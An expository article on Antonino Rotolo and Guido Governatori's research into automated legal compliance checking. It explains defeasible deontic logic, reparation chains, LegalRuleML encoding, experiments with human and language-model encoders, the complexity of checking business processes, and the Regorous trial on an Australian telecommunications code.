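# Antonino Rotolo on automated legal compliance checking and machine-readable norms

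## Who Antonino Rotolo is and what compliance checking involves

Legal compliance checking means finding out whether an organisation's activities fit the law that binds it. A bank or a hospital has some description of what its people and systems do, including who receives a request, who approves it, and which data go where and in what order. It also has obligations under statutes, regulations, contracts with business partners and industry standards. Traditionally, a lawyer or compliance officer reads both the description and the obligations and compares them. Antonino Rotolo, a philosopher of law at the University of Bologna, has worked since the early 2000s on methods that let a computer do part of this comparison, mostly with the logician Guido Governatori.

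Business processes often fail to match an organisation's obligations because different people write the two. A business process, in this literature, is a model of the tasks an organisation carries out and the orders in which they may occur. In *The Journey to Business Process Compliance*, Governatori and Sadiq (2009) say that organisations typically specify their processes independently of their obligations. They blame a lack of guidelines and tools for deriving a process from a contract, and a tradition of treating contracts and processes as separate.

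An organisation can look for mismatches before, during or after the work. A design-time check examines the model before anyone carries it out. It can cover every course of events the model allows, including rare ones, but it cannot show whether staff will follow the model. Monitoring follows a case while it runs, so a warning may still come early enough to stop the next step. Auditors work from the records afterwards, when they know what happened but can no longer prevent it.

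Governatori and Rotolo (2010), in *A conceptually rich model of business process compliance*, lean towards prevention. They specify a language for process models that can embed legal constraints in procedures, and they discuss the computational requirements of checking compliance at runtime or enforcing it at design time. Design-time enforcement helps because a company may run one procedure thousands of times, so one unlawful step in the design can cause thousands of violations. For AI, there is another reason to prevent violations. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, accept liability and sanctions in principle but expect them to work poorly in practice, because AI systems are complex and pervasive.

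### Rotolo and his co-authors

Rotolo, born in 1971, earned a degree in philosophy at Bologna and, in 2000, a doctorate in philosophy of law at Padua. He spent part of the doctorate in the computer science department of King's College London and later made four research visits to Brisbane. According to the University of Bologna's page *Antonino Rotolo*, he has been a full professor since 2014 and was vice-rector for research from 2015 to 2021. Since 2024 he has coordinated EUSAiR, a European project on regulatory sandboxes for AI, which are settings where companies can test systems under a regulator's supervision. The page also lists him as head of Alma AI, the university's institute for human-centred artificial intelligence, although the curriculum on the same page dates that post to 2023–2025.

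Rotolo has been interested in rules with exceptions since the start of his career. In 1999–2000 he led an Italian research project on the defeasibility of normative reasoning, and his university lists a 2002 paper with Artosi and Governatori on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an old conclusion. In 2005 he, Governatori, Giovanni Sartor and others modelled how legal norms change. He and Governatori published a logic of violations in 2006 and applied it to business processes in 2008 and 2010. *Norm Compliance in Business Process Modeling* (2010) extended their earlier Formal Contract Logic (FCL) into Process Compliance Logic (PCL). FCL and PCL are forerunners of defeasible deontic logic, the system at the centre of the later work. In 2011 Rotolo and several others co-wrote a paper on LegalRuleML, an XML-based format for exchanging legal rules between programs. A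 2019 paper with Governatori dealt with time in compliance checking. He then worked on the EU AI Act with Claudio Novelli and Governatori in 2023, and with Beatrice Ferrigno and others in 2025.

*Logic and the Law*, by Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor (2021), is the fullest statement of the framework. It is a chapter of about a hundred pages in a handbook of deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. Its third and longest part brings together their earlier results using defeasible logic, which goes back to the philosopher Donald Nute.

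### Why ordinary logic fits the law badly

In this work, a norm is a legal rule that makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted under stated conditions. Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor call the authoritative text, such as a sentence in a statute, a "provision", and use "norm" for the result of interpreting one or more provisions. A computer that reasons with norms therefore depends on an interpretation someone has already made.

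Some philosophers have doubted that logic can deal with norms. An argument is usually called valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, but "close the door" is neither true nor false, and on this view neither is a norm. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen added that a norm is valid because an authorised person enacted it, regardless of what follows logically from a more general norm. Rotolo and Sartor (2024) review the replies in *Logical Models for Private International Law*. Alf Ross held that inference among norms preserves validity instead of truth. Other writers gave up the logic of norms and turned to statements about norms, such as "this code forbids smoking here", which can be true or false. The second reply seems enough for compliance checking, since a compliance officer wants to know what the existing norms require in a given situation.

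Rotolo and Sartor reject the sceptics' wholesale objection. They are more neutral towards the milder objection that logic captures only a few aspects of legal reasoning, and they do not claim that logic can clarify every aspect of law. They also cite the American judge Richard Posner, who observed that logic leads from premises to a conclusion but does not supply the premises, a limit that the later technical work does not remove.

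Even for someone who accepts logic in law, classical logic is a poor tool because it is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. New information can defeat a legal conclusion. Article 2051 of the Italian civil code makes whoever has custody of a thing liable for harm it causes, unless they can show that a fortuitous event was to blame. A lawyer who knows only about the custody and the damage will conclude that the person is liable. Evidence of a fortuitous event defeats that conclusion, although the lawyer made no mistake. H. L. A. Hart made the same observation about contracts in 1951: all the positive conditions for a valid contract may be present and something may still defeat it. Drafters could try to write every exception into the rule, but Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor think that no statement of a norm can mention every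 issue that might turn out to matter.

Norms also conflict. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one conflict between two clauses would make the whole code useless for reasoning. Lawyers have principles for settling such conflicts. A more specific norm prevails over a general one (*lex specialis*), a higher authority's norm over a lower authority's (*lex superior*), and a later norm over an earlier one (*lex posterior*). These principles can themselves conflict, as when a recent general statute meets an older and more specific one, and some researchers have concluded that the principles must also be open to being overridden.

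Compliance checking also has to deal with broken rules. Section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units for those who do. The duty to pay arises only when someone has failed in another duty. Deontic logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation and have written a great deal about how to represent it. In 2006, Governatori and Rotolo proposed the reparation chain, an ordered list of obligations in which each later one comes into force when the one before it is violated.

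### Defeasible reasoning in a small example

Defeasible logic replaces the unbreakable "if … then" with a weaker one. A defeasible rule, written "conditions ⇒ conclusion", is a rule whose conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides it. Defeasible deontic logic adds obligations and permissions. Suppose that a company must obey two norms: processing personal data is forbidden, and the consent of the person concerned permits it. (Real data protection law recognises other grounds besides consent.) With O for "obligatory", P for "permitted" and ¬ for "not", the norms become:

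```
r1:  PersonalData  ⇒  O ¬Process
r2:  Consent       ⇒  P Process
r2 > r1
```

Rule r1 forbids processing the data by making it obligatory not to process it. The last line is part of the superiority relation, which determines which of two conflicting rules prevails. The only other component is the set of facts known about the case.

To establish a conclusion, the program first looks for a rule that supports it and whose conditions all hold. It then checks every rule that supports the opposite. It draws the conclusion only if each opposing rule either has an unmet condition or loses to a stronger rule that supports the conclusion and whose conditions all hold.

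Suppose the only fact is that the company holds personal data. Rule r1 applies but r2 doesn't, because its condition isn't met, so the program concludes that processing is forbidden. If the company processes the data anyway, that is a violation but not a contradiction, because an obligation can coexist with a fact that breaches it. Now suppose the person has also consented. Both rules apply, but r2 is stronger, so the program concludes that processing is permitted, even though no rule was deleted and no earlier fact was corrected.

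A further norm can bring it back. Let r3 forbid processing when the person who consented is a child, and let r3 be stronger than r2:

| Facts | Rules that apply | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalData | r1 | Processing is forbidden |
| PersonalData, Consent | r1, r2 | Processing is permitted |
| PersonalData, Consent, Child | r1, r2, r3 | Processing is forbidden |

Without the superiority relation r2 > r1, the two rules would block each other in the second case, and the program would derive neither the prohibition nor the permission. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012), which Rotolo co-wrote, illustrates such a deadlock with one rule that forbids vehicles to enter a park and another that requires them to enter in an emergency. As long as no one has ranked the two rules, entering is permitted only in the weak sense that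 the program cannot prove a prohibition. A strong permission needs an explicit permissive norm, such as r2. A company would therefore be unwise to treat a deadlock between two norms as clearance. If the person encoding the law ranked r1 above r2 by mistake, the program would report that processing is forbidden despite the consent, without indicating an error.

The logic has one more device, the defeater, a rule that can block another rule's conclusion but proves nothing itself. Its use becomes clear when someone tries to write the consent exception with obligations alone. The rule "Consent ⇒ O Process", ranked above r1, does remove the prohibition, but it also obliges the company to process the data of everyone who consents, which no legislator intended. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues make the point with a traffic sign that permits U-turns: encoded as a stronger obligation, it would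 force every driver to turn round. Written as a defeater, with a wavy arrow, the exception becomes:

```
d:  Consent  ⇝  O Process
```

This stops r1 from establishing the prohibition and creates no duty to process anything. The 2012 paper treats defeaters and permissive rules such as r2 as largely equivalent ways to express an explicit exception to a prohibition. It also shows that the time needed to compute all the conclusions grows only linearly with the size of the rule set. This makes the reasoning more practical to automate, since many logics that allow exceptions need far more computation.

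### From single cases to whole processes

The rules above settle one situation at a time, whereas a business process generates a series of situations, and often several possible series. To check a process, someone must first encode the relevant norms as rules and rank them. They must also list the process's tasks, the orders in which the tasks may occur, and an annotation for each task, which is a formal statement of what is true once the task is done. A program can then work out which obligations are in force at each point and whether the process meets them.

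An online shop might have three tasks: record the customer's address, ask for consent, and pass the address to a courier. Suppose the first task is annotated to show that the shop now holds personal data, the second that the customer has consented, and the third that the shop has processed the data. If the shop asks for consent before it calls the courier, r2 applies in time and the program finds no violation. If the model also allows the courier task to come before the request for consent, only r1 applies at that moment, and the program reports a violation for that order. Both versions have the same tasks and norms, so a reader who looked only at the list of tasks would miss the fault. The program would also miss it if the annotation for the courier task left out that passing on an address counts as processing.

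## Turning a legal text into rules a machine can read

The online shop example needed only a prohibition and an exception. Most contracts and statutes also contain deadlines and penalties, and legislators amend statutes, so an encoder has more to decide. In one clause Governatori and Rotolo used in 2010, a customer who receives an invoice must pay within seven days. A first attempt to encode it might be "Invoice ⇒ O Pay", but this leaves out the deadline and doesn't specify the type of duty.

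### What kind of obligation it is

In their 2010 work, Governatori and Rotolo distinguish obligations by what counts as meeting them. A punctual obligation requires an act at one particular moment, such as appearing in court at ten o'clock. A maintenance obligation requires compliance at every instant of a period, as with a duty to keep customer records encrypted. An achievement obligation also covers a period, but doing the required thing once during it is enough.

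Paying an invoice is an achievement obligation. If the encoder marked it as a maintenance obligation, the program would report a violation on the first day without payment, even though the customer still had six days to pay.

For an achievement obligation, the encoder must also decide whether the duty continues after its deadline. A customer who hasn't paid by the seventh day still owes the money on the eighth, so this obligation persists. A duty to submit a tender by noon normally lapses at noon, because nobody will accept a late one.

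Whoever writes the rule must also decide whether a person can satisfy the obligation in advance. The 2010 papers call an obligation that allows this preemptive. Suppose the customer pays on 1 March and the invoice arrives on 3 March. If early payment counts, the customer has already met the obligation when it arises. If it doesn't, the program reports a violation after 10 March unless the customer pays again. Early payment should count here, but a company that must inform its customers after a data breach can't rely on a general warning it sent the month before.

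The words "must pay within seven days" determine only part of the machine-readable rule. The encoder has to get the rest from the surrounding law, the purpose of the clause or a lawyer.

### Joining a duty to its remedy

Suppose the contract also says that a customer who misses the deadline must pay with interest. An encoder who works clause by clause will write two rules:

```
p1:  Invoice                    ⇒  O PayWithin7Days
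p2:  Invoice, ¬PayWithin7Days   ⇒  O PayWithInterest
```

Governatori and Rotolo's 2006 logic of violations can combine them into one, using the reparation chain:

```
p3:  Invoice  ⇒  O PayWithin7Days ⊗ O PayWithInterest
```

In OA ⊗ OB, B becomes obligatory only as compensation for violating OA, so ⊗ differs from "or". Under p3, a customer who pays late violates a duty, and paying the interest compensates for the violation. If the duty were to pay on time *or* pay late with interest, the customer could choose to pay late without breaking any rule.

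The two rules can be merged because one of p2's conditions is exactly that p1's obligation has not been met. The program drops that condition, keeps any others, and adds p2's conclusion to the end of p1's. This makes p2 redundant, because it applies only when there is an invoice and the customer has not paid in time, and p3 already imposes the obligation to pay with interest in that situation. In this example p1 is redundant too, since p3 starts with the same obligation under the same condition.

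Merging p1 and p2 into a chain shortens the list and records that paying the interest repairs the failure to pay on time. If the two are kept apart, a program that examines a late payer finds one broken obligation and one fulfilled obligation, with nothing connecting them.

However, an encoder can't always delete both original rules. If only business customers owed interest, p2 and the merged rule would both have the extra condition "Business". The encoder would have to keep p1, because otherwise private customers would have no duty to pay.

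The program also needs a test for when a violation has happened. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests. The program can move to the next obligation only when it has evidence that the person did not do what was required, or it can move on whenever it lacks evidence that they did. If the shop has lost its payment records, a customer owes interest under the second test but not under the first. The encoder who picks a test is also choosing who bears the burden of proof, and may not notice.

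### Deadlines and changes in the law

In p3, "PayWithin7Days" is a label. The logic has no way to count days, so something outside it has to decide whether the label is true. In *Time and compensation mechanisms in checking legal compliance*, Governatori and Rotolo (2019) add time to the 2006 logic so that it can handle different types of obligation and different temporal constraints on them. They keep the reparation chains because someone who fulfils a reparative obligation often still ends up in a legally acceptable situation.

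Adding time to the rule reveals a gap in the invoice contract. The customer's duty to pay interest begins when the seven days run out, but the contract sets no deadline for paying it. An achievement obligation without a deadline can never be violated, so a program would wait indefinitely for the interest, and any later obligation in the chain would never come into force.

Norms need dates of their own as well, because legislators change them. Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, in *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, a 2005 paper that Rotolo co-wrote, put three times into a rule:

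```
(a : t  ⇒  b : t′) : t″
```

Here the condition holds at time t, the conclusion holds at t′, and the rule is in force at t″. Every conclusion also has a viewpoint, the date whose version of the law the program applies.

Retroactive changes show why the viewpoint is necessary. Suppose a statute imposes interest on late payments from January, and in June parliament annuls it with effect from January. A customer who paid late in March owed interest under the law as it stood in March, but not under the law as it stands in July. An auditor judging whether the accounts department acted properly in March needs the March version, while a customer who wants the interest back needs the July version. The 2005 paper calls this branching "time-forking". A program that overwrote the old rule would lose the March version.

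Governatori and colleagues treat a change in the law as the conclusion of another rule, so a change can depend on an uncertain future event. Besides annulment, they cover substitution, which replaces part or all of a rule, and derogation, which limits its effects. Their example of derogation is a national income tax of 30% with a rate of 25% for residents of Emilia-Romagna. They encode this by adding a rule with the lower rate and residence as an extra condition, and a defeater that stops the national rule from applying to those residents. They also list twelve basic conflicts between changes, such as an annulment and a substitution that affect the same rule at the same time. To keep the system manageable, they assume that each rule corresponds to one indivisible provision, though this is often not true of real statutes.

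### Writing the rules in LegalRuleML

Rules in this notation suit logicians, but different organisations' programs need a common file format. In 2009 Rotolo, Governatori and Thomas Gordon published requirements for exchanging legal rules between systems, and in 2011 Rotolo and five others published the LegalRuleML paper. A committee of OASIS, a body that publishes open technical standards, then developed the format. *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* became an official OASIS standard on 30 August 2021. Monica Palmirani of the University of Bologna and Governatori chaired the committee and edited the standard with four others. Rotolo was not a chair or editor, and the standard cites his work but does not list him as a participant.

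LegalRuleML has elements for the parts of defeasible deontic logic that encoders have used so far: obligations, permissions and prohibitions, defeasible rules and defeaters, and statements that one rule overrides another. An encoder can also link a rule, or part of one, to the exact passage of law behind it, and can record who wrote the encoding, the jurisdiction, and the dates on which a norm enters into force or takes effect. One passage may give rise to several rules, and one rule may draw on several passages. When parliament amends a section, the links help whoever maintains the encoding find every rule that came from it.

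Here is the invoice chain in simplified form, following the patterns in the specification:

```xml
<lrml:Association>
  <lrml:appliesSource keyref="#clause5"/>
  <lrml:toTarget keyref="#ps1"/>
</lrml:Association>

<lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="ps1">
  <ruleml:Rule key=":invoiceRule" closure="universal">
    <lrml:hasStrength><lrml:DefeasibleStrength/></lrml:hasStrength>
    <ruleml:if>
      <ruleml:Atom>
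        <ruleml:Rel iri=":receivesInvoice"/><ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var>
      </ruleml:Atom>
    </ruleml:if>
    <ruleml:then>
      <lrml:SuborderList>
        <lrml:Obligation iri="ex:achievementObligation">
          <ruleml:Atom>
            <ruleml:Rel iri=":payWithin7Days"/><ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var>
          </ruleml:Atom>
        </lrml:Obligation>
        <lrml:Obligation iri="ex:achievementObligation">
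          <ruleml:Atom>
            <ruleml:Rel iri=":payWithInterest"/><ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var>
          </ruleml:Atom>
        </lrml:Obligation>
      </lrml:SuborderList>
    </ruleml:then>
  </ruleml:Rule>
</lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>
```

The opening block links the rule to clause 5 of the contract. The address "ex:achievementObligation" points to a definition stored elsewhere, because the standard does not specify the subtypes of obligation. Two programs can therefore read the same file and treat early payment differently unless they share that definition.

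The standard's "suborder list" expresses the reparation chain. An item on the list holds if all the items before it have been violated. OASIS credits the idea to Governatori and Rotolo's 2006 paper and repeats their method of merging rules. According to the specification, a permission should come only at the end of a list, because nobody can violate a permission and anything after it would never come into force. When one penalty in a contract covers many duties, an encoder can write the penalty once and link it to each duty, which keeps the rules close to the layout of the text.

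An encoder can use a suborder list wrongly and produce a file that is valid XML but misstates the law. The specification's own worked example may do this. It encodes section 29 of the Australian credit act, which sets a civil penalty and also a criminal penalty of 200 penalty units, two years' imprisonment, or both. The example puts the three criminal options in a suborder list. Read literally, the offender goes to prison only after failing to pay the fine, and faces both punishments only after also avoiding prison. The statute presents the three options as alternatives from the start.

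LegalRuleML is a format, so a separate program has to load the rules and draw conclusions from them. The Australian research centre NICTA supplied one such program, SPINdle, for testing the standard.

### When a text has more than one reading

Another of the specification's examples comes from a case before the Bologna tribunal. An Italian law of 1990 granted freelancers a benefit based on income "earned and reported for tax purposes" in the second year before the application. Under the tax rules of the time, people reported their income the year after they earned it, so no income was earned and reported in the same year. A literal encoding would produce a rule that never applied to anyone. For an application in 1998, the freelancer wanted to use the income earned in 1996, while the other party wanted to use the income reported in 1996, which was earned in 1995. The judge sided with the freelancer.

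LegalRuleML can store all three readings as mutually exclusive alternatives, each with its author, and then mark the one the judge chose. This helps a company test a process against both sides' interpretations of a disputed clause. But someone must first notice the ambiguity, because an encoder who sees only one reading will write a single rule.

Ambiguity of this kind is sometimes deliberate. In their introduction to the Journal of Applied Logics' *Reasoning for Legal AI* (2019), Livio Robaldo and Leendert van der Torre point out that legislators use vague terms because they cannot predict every situation, and that judges sometimes interpret even identical cases in incompatible ways. They regard multiple interpretations as the major known problem in getting from legal texts to automated reasoning.

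### How long encoding takes and how far coders agree

The best timing data come from Cristani and colleagues, who taught the basics of the logic to a group of jurists and non-jurists. They kept the fourteen people who correctly coded a trial text and a scenario. Each person then encoded seven passages of Italian law, between 673 and 2,344 characters long. The work took an average of 3.99 seconds per character, or about two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. Rates ranged from 54 minutes to almost three hours a page. Expertise helped only a little, with a correlation of −0.29 between coders' ratings of their own legal knowledge and the time they needed.

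The same paper estimates how long it would take to encode the whole Italian criminal code. The rules alone would take 485 hours, and test scenarios and corrections would bring the total to 2,813. That much work may be justified for a code that thousands of organisations use. It is harder to justify for one company's contracts, or for all European legislation, which Robaldo and van der Torre put at 170,000 pages. At two hours a page, encoding that legislation would take 340,000 hours before any testing.

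Cristani and colleagues call legal coding reliable because coders got only 6% of the test scenarios wrong on average. That figure is probably low as a general estimate, because the coders had passed a selection test and had corrected their rules after exchanging them with others, and the same group coded both the laws and the scenarios. Cristani and colleagues expect more errors if different people code the laws and the scenarios.

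The coders also disagreed about the legal significance of some facts. In one scenario, a man poisons his brother with arsenic after years of mistreatment. The expected encoding leads to life imprisonment because the killer used poison and acted with premeditation. One coder argued, as a lawyer could in court, that the mistreatment was provocation, a mitigating circumstance that might offset the poison, though probably not the premeditation.

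A different experiment measured agreement directly. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, summarise its results. Three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act, first independently and then after agreeing on a common set of terms:

| What the coders had in common | Working independently | With agreed terms |
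|---|---|---|
| Identical terms | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms with the same meaning | about 50% | 85% |
| Identical rules | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules with the same meaning | 3% | 26–53% |

A shared vocabulary clearly helps and takes little effort, but about half or more of the rules still differed in meaning. The experiment had only three coders, and it compared their rules, not the verdicts those rules would produce. Two sets of rules can look different and still agree on most cases, which may be why this result seems so much worse than the 6% error rate. Verdicts matter more for compliance checking, but a company that hired one of these coders could not assume that another would have written the same rules.

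### Using language models as encoders

Large language models could reduce the cost of turning legal text into rules. Horner and colleagues tested eight of them, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on the complaint-handling sections of an Australian telecommunications code. They split the text into 22 short passages and gave the models step-by-step instructions and three worked examples. They then compared the output with 52 rules that experts had written.

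The best setups reproduced 36 of the 52 rules in full, or 69%. GPT-4o was the most precise when it received all the passages at once. In that setup, 29 of its 36 rules matched the experts' rules, but it missed 23 of the experts' 52. No model confused an obligation with a permission or a prohibition in the final comparison. The scores slightly understate the models' performance, because the comparison counted a rule as wrong if the experts had left it out, even when the code supported it. These models are now well behind the best available, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

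The models mistakenly invented new names for the same idea in different passages, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days", which a reasoner treats as unrelated facts. When the researchers supplied a list of the names already used, the models reused them more often but in the wrong places. The experiment did not test whether a model can rank conflicting rules, because it left out the superiority relation, which the passages rarely called for.

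Cross-references caused a similar failure. The code allows a supplier to close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a suitable condition for compliance with those clauses but never used it when they encoded the clauses, so nothing in the rule set could make it true. A supplier that had followed all of those clauses would still need the customer's consent to close the complaint, and each rule would look correct to someone who read it on its own.

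Rotolo is not an author of any of these three experiments, although Governatori co-wrote all of them.

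## Checking an organisation's process against the rules

Once someone has encoded and ranked the rules, a program can apply them to a process. The algorithm that Governatori and Rotolo published in 2010 takes one path at a time, where a path is one way of executing the process from start to end. It goes through the tasks in order and keeps two lists, one of what is true so far and one of which obligations are in force.

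### Following one path

After each task, the program adds the task's annotation to the list of facts. If a new fact contradicts an old one, the new one replaces it. With L for the old facts and A for the annotation, the updated list is:

```
L ⊕ A  =  (L without the opposite of anything in A)  ∪  A
```

For instance, a deposit makes "positive balance" true, and a later withdrawal annotated "¬positive balance" removes it. All other facts carry over unchanged, so if an encoder forgets to annotate the withdrawal, the program treats the account as in credit for the rest of the path.

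The program then runs the rules on the current facts, as in the consent example, to find out which obligations have come into force. It adds those still open from earlier tasks and checks each one against the facts. The result depends on the type of obligation:

| Type of obligation | Its content is true | Its content is not true |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Fulfilled | Violated |
| Maintenance | Respected so far | Violated |
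| Achievement | Fulfilled | Unfulfilled until the deadline, then violated |

After a violation, the program moves to the next obligation in the reparation chain. If the path fulfils that obligation, the violation counts as compensated. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, also counts a violation as compensated if the path fulfils only a later obligation in the chain, but mentions a stricter version that doesn't.

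A path through a process may be violation-free, or it may be repaired, meaning that it has violations but compensates for all of them. A process can comply on every path or only on some. The 2010 work calls these "absolute" and "weak" compliance, and later papers call them "full" and "partial". The term "weak" is ambiguous, because Governatori's 2014 paper uses it both for a repaired path and for a process with at least one compliant path. A process that complies only on some paths gives an organisation little assurance, since its staff may take a non-compliant one.

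### Opening a bank account

Governatori and Rotolo illustrate the method with a bank that opens accounts for new and existing customers. In simplified notation, its rules on records and balances are:

```
b1:  CheckIdentity   ⇒  O RecordIdentity
b2:  Account         ⇒  O PositiveBalance ⊗ O ManagerApproval
b3:  Account, VIP    ⇒  P ¬PositiveBalance
b3 > b2
```

The bank must keep a record of each identity check. An account must stay in credit, but a manager's approval can repair a breach, and VIP customers are exempt.

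On the new-customer path, one task is annotated to show that the bank has checked the customer's identity. This triggers b1, but no task on the path makes "RecordIdentity" true. Because b1 has no repair, the path ends with an uncompensated violation, so not every path through the process is compliant.

The clerk might save a record as part of the identity check, in which case the bank is complying and the annotation is incomplete. If nobody saves a record, the process needs a task for saving one. The program gives the same report in both cases, so someone who knows how the bank works has to decide which correction to make.

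The balance rule is more delicate. In the example, another task comes between opening the account and paying in the first deposit. For an ordinary customer, the program's results are:

| Task | What becomes true | Duty to keep the account in credit |
|---|---|---|
| Open the account | Account | Comes into force |
| Intermediate task | Nothing about the balance | Violated, so a manager must approve |
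| Pay in the deposit | PositiveBalance | The earlier violation remains |

Keeping an account in credit is a maintenance obligation, which has no grace period. After the intermediate task, the account exists but is still empty, so the algorithm reports a violation. (The 2010 paper's prose walk-through lists the obligation only as unfulfilled at this point, which doesn't match its printed algorithm.) The deposit comes too late to prevent the violation and doesn't repair it, because the only repair in b2 is a manager's approval. For a VIP customer, b3 overrides b2, so the account can stay empty without a violation.

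Few bank managers would regard a delay of one task as a breach. The modeller could avoid the violation by combining the opening and the deposit into a single task, though nothing would change for the customer. The encoder could instead turn the duty into an achievement obligation, which the deposit would fulfil, but the program would then not flag a withdrawal that emptied the account a week later. A better rule would probably start the maintenance obligation at the first deposit and set a separate deadline for that deposit, though the wording "accounts must maintain a positive balance" includes neither condition.

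### The number of paths

Checking one path is fast because the time grows linearly. The difficulty is the number of paths. Ten successive choices between two options give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. Parallel work adds more, since two branches of five tasks each can run side by side in 252 different orders. A process with the ten choices followed by the two branches has 258,048 paths. A loop makes the number infinite unless someone limits the repetitions.

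A program might avoid listing all the paths, and later research has established when this is possible. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, bring together results for processes without loops whose parts are properly nested. The difficulty depends on how many obligations there are, whether they are conditional, and whether their terms are single facts or logical formulas such as "A or not B":

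| Obligations | Is every path compliant? | Is some path compliant? |
|---|---|---|
| One, always in force, single facts | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| One, conditional, single facts | Polynomial time | Unknown in 2021 |
| Several, single facts | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| One or several, with formulas | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

A polynomial-time method is one whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows such a method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems. In an NP-complete problem, it is easy to confirm a compliant path once someone has found it, and in a coNP-complete problem, it is easy to confirm a path that breaks the rules.

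Finding one compliant path can be harder than checking whether every path complies. A program can check every path by taking each obligation separately and looking for a path that breaks it. A compliant path has to satisfy all the obligations at once, and a choice that satisfies one may break another.

In *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020) use the first idea to obtain the polynomial result. They describe the patterns of tasks that would violate each obligation and represent the process as a tree of nested blocks. They then look for parts of those patterns in the smallest blocks and combine the results up the tree until they cover the whole process.

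This shortcut doesn't work when obligations are written as formulas, even if there is only one obligation. The 2021 proof takes an arbitrary logical formula and builds a process with a two-way choice for each variable that makes it true or false, so the paths cover every combination of values. The only norm is a maintenance obligation to keep the formula true. Every path complies exactly when the formula is true under all combinations, and testing that is known to be coNP-complete.

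The restriction to loop-free, nested processes still allows many process models. *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance*, by Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, cites a count in which 406 of the 604 reference models in a collection from the software company SAP had this structure. The limits on the norms matter more. The obligations in the polynomial result have a trigger, a requirement and a deadline, but no repairs or exceptions, so the result doesn't cover the bank's balance rule. An encoder could put the exception into the trigger, as "Account and not VIP", but the trigger would then be a formula, which puts the problem in the last row of the table.

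### Trying it on a real code

Worst-case results don't show how long a typical process takes to check. The best practical evidence comes from Regorous, a compliance checker that Governatori's group built at NICTA. The tool uses FCL and the reparation chains from Rotolo's joint work with Governatori, though Rotolo is not an author of the paper on its trial. Regorous generates the paths of a process, follows each one as described above, and calls the SPINdle reasoner to evaluate the rules. If it finds a problem, it lists the paths, tasks, rules and obligations involved.

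In May and June 2012, the group tested Regorous on the complaint-handling section of a new Australian telecommunications code, a few months before the code took effect. They encoded the section by hand as 176 rules, of which 33 defined terms. Achievement obligations, which are duties to do something by a certain point, were by far the most common type, with 90 distinct ones against 11 maintenance obligations. The encoding needed only seven rankings between rules and two compensations, so the more unusual parts of the logic were necessary but rarely used.

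The company that took part had no formal process models, so the researchers drew them with employees who knew the code. Regorous found several places where the existing processes would break the code. The company already knew about some of these problems, but others were new to its business analysts, who accepted them as genuine. The team then corrected the processes and added new ones that the code required, which gave six models. Five took seconds to check. The largest, with 41 tasks and 12 decision points, took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

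The trial shows that the method can find real problems in a real company at a tolerable speed. But Governatori doesn't report how many problems the tool missed, how many false alarms it raised, or how long the encoding and annotation took. The tool's results also weren't compared with a lawyer's review of the same processes. Drawing the models may itself have revealed some of the faults, since nobody had written the processes down before.

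Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because the source code of Regorous isn't public. SPINdle is freely available, but its public version has no operator for reparation chains. It also accepts only whole statements such as "the licensee publishes the results", so a rule about all licensees has to be copied for each one, which slows the program down. On a software-licence example with eight norms, copied 200 times, SPINdle took more than 15 seconds on an ordinary PC, while Clingo, a general-purpose logic solver, was considerably faster. Reasoners that explain their conclusions can be much slower still. With the original eight norms and 50 situations, Arg2P, which builds a graph of the arguments for and against each conclusion, took more than 30 minutes, while the solver DLV2 took less than 0.06 seconds. These tests used artificial data and left out deadlines, so they are a better guide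 to the programs' relative speed than to how any of them would perform on a real statute.

Regorous went further than most work in the field. López and Hildebrandt (2024), in *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, searched nine databases and narrowed 5,018 results to 46 studies. Most offered concepts and a prototype. Few involved the lawyers or compliance staff who would use such a tool, and most didn't deal with changes in the law. The search ended in September 2017, so the review can't show whether the field has improved since. They do mention one later success, a set of tools from their own project that they say is now widely used in Danish government organisations.

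### The dispute over temporal logic

The review also found that the usual technique in the field is model checking, in which a program tests whether a system's possible behaviour satisfies a formula. The hardware and software industries have used it for years. The formulas are often written in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events with operators such as G ("always from now on") and F ("at some time from now on"). An organisation that could write its legal duties in this logic could use these mature tools.

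Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, doubts that it can. He invents a privacy act with three provisions. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order. Destroying illegally collected information before looking at it makes up for the collection. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. This makes up for the first violation, but the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. About a dozen legal professionals, including senior judges, agreed with this reading.

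Governatori translates "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "happens at some time". The third provision then becomes:

```
G ¬Personal  →  G ¬Medical
```

Under the formula, if the organisation never collects personal information, it must never collect medical information. The organisation has collected personal information, so the condition is false and the formula places no limit on medical information. All the formulas in his translation are true, and a model checker would report that the organisation complied.

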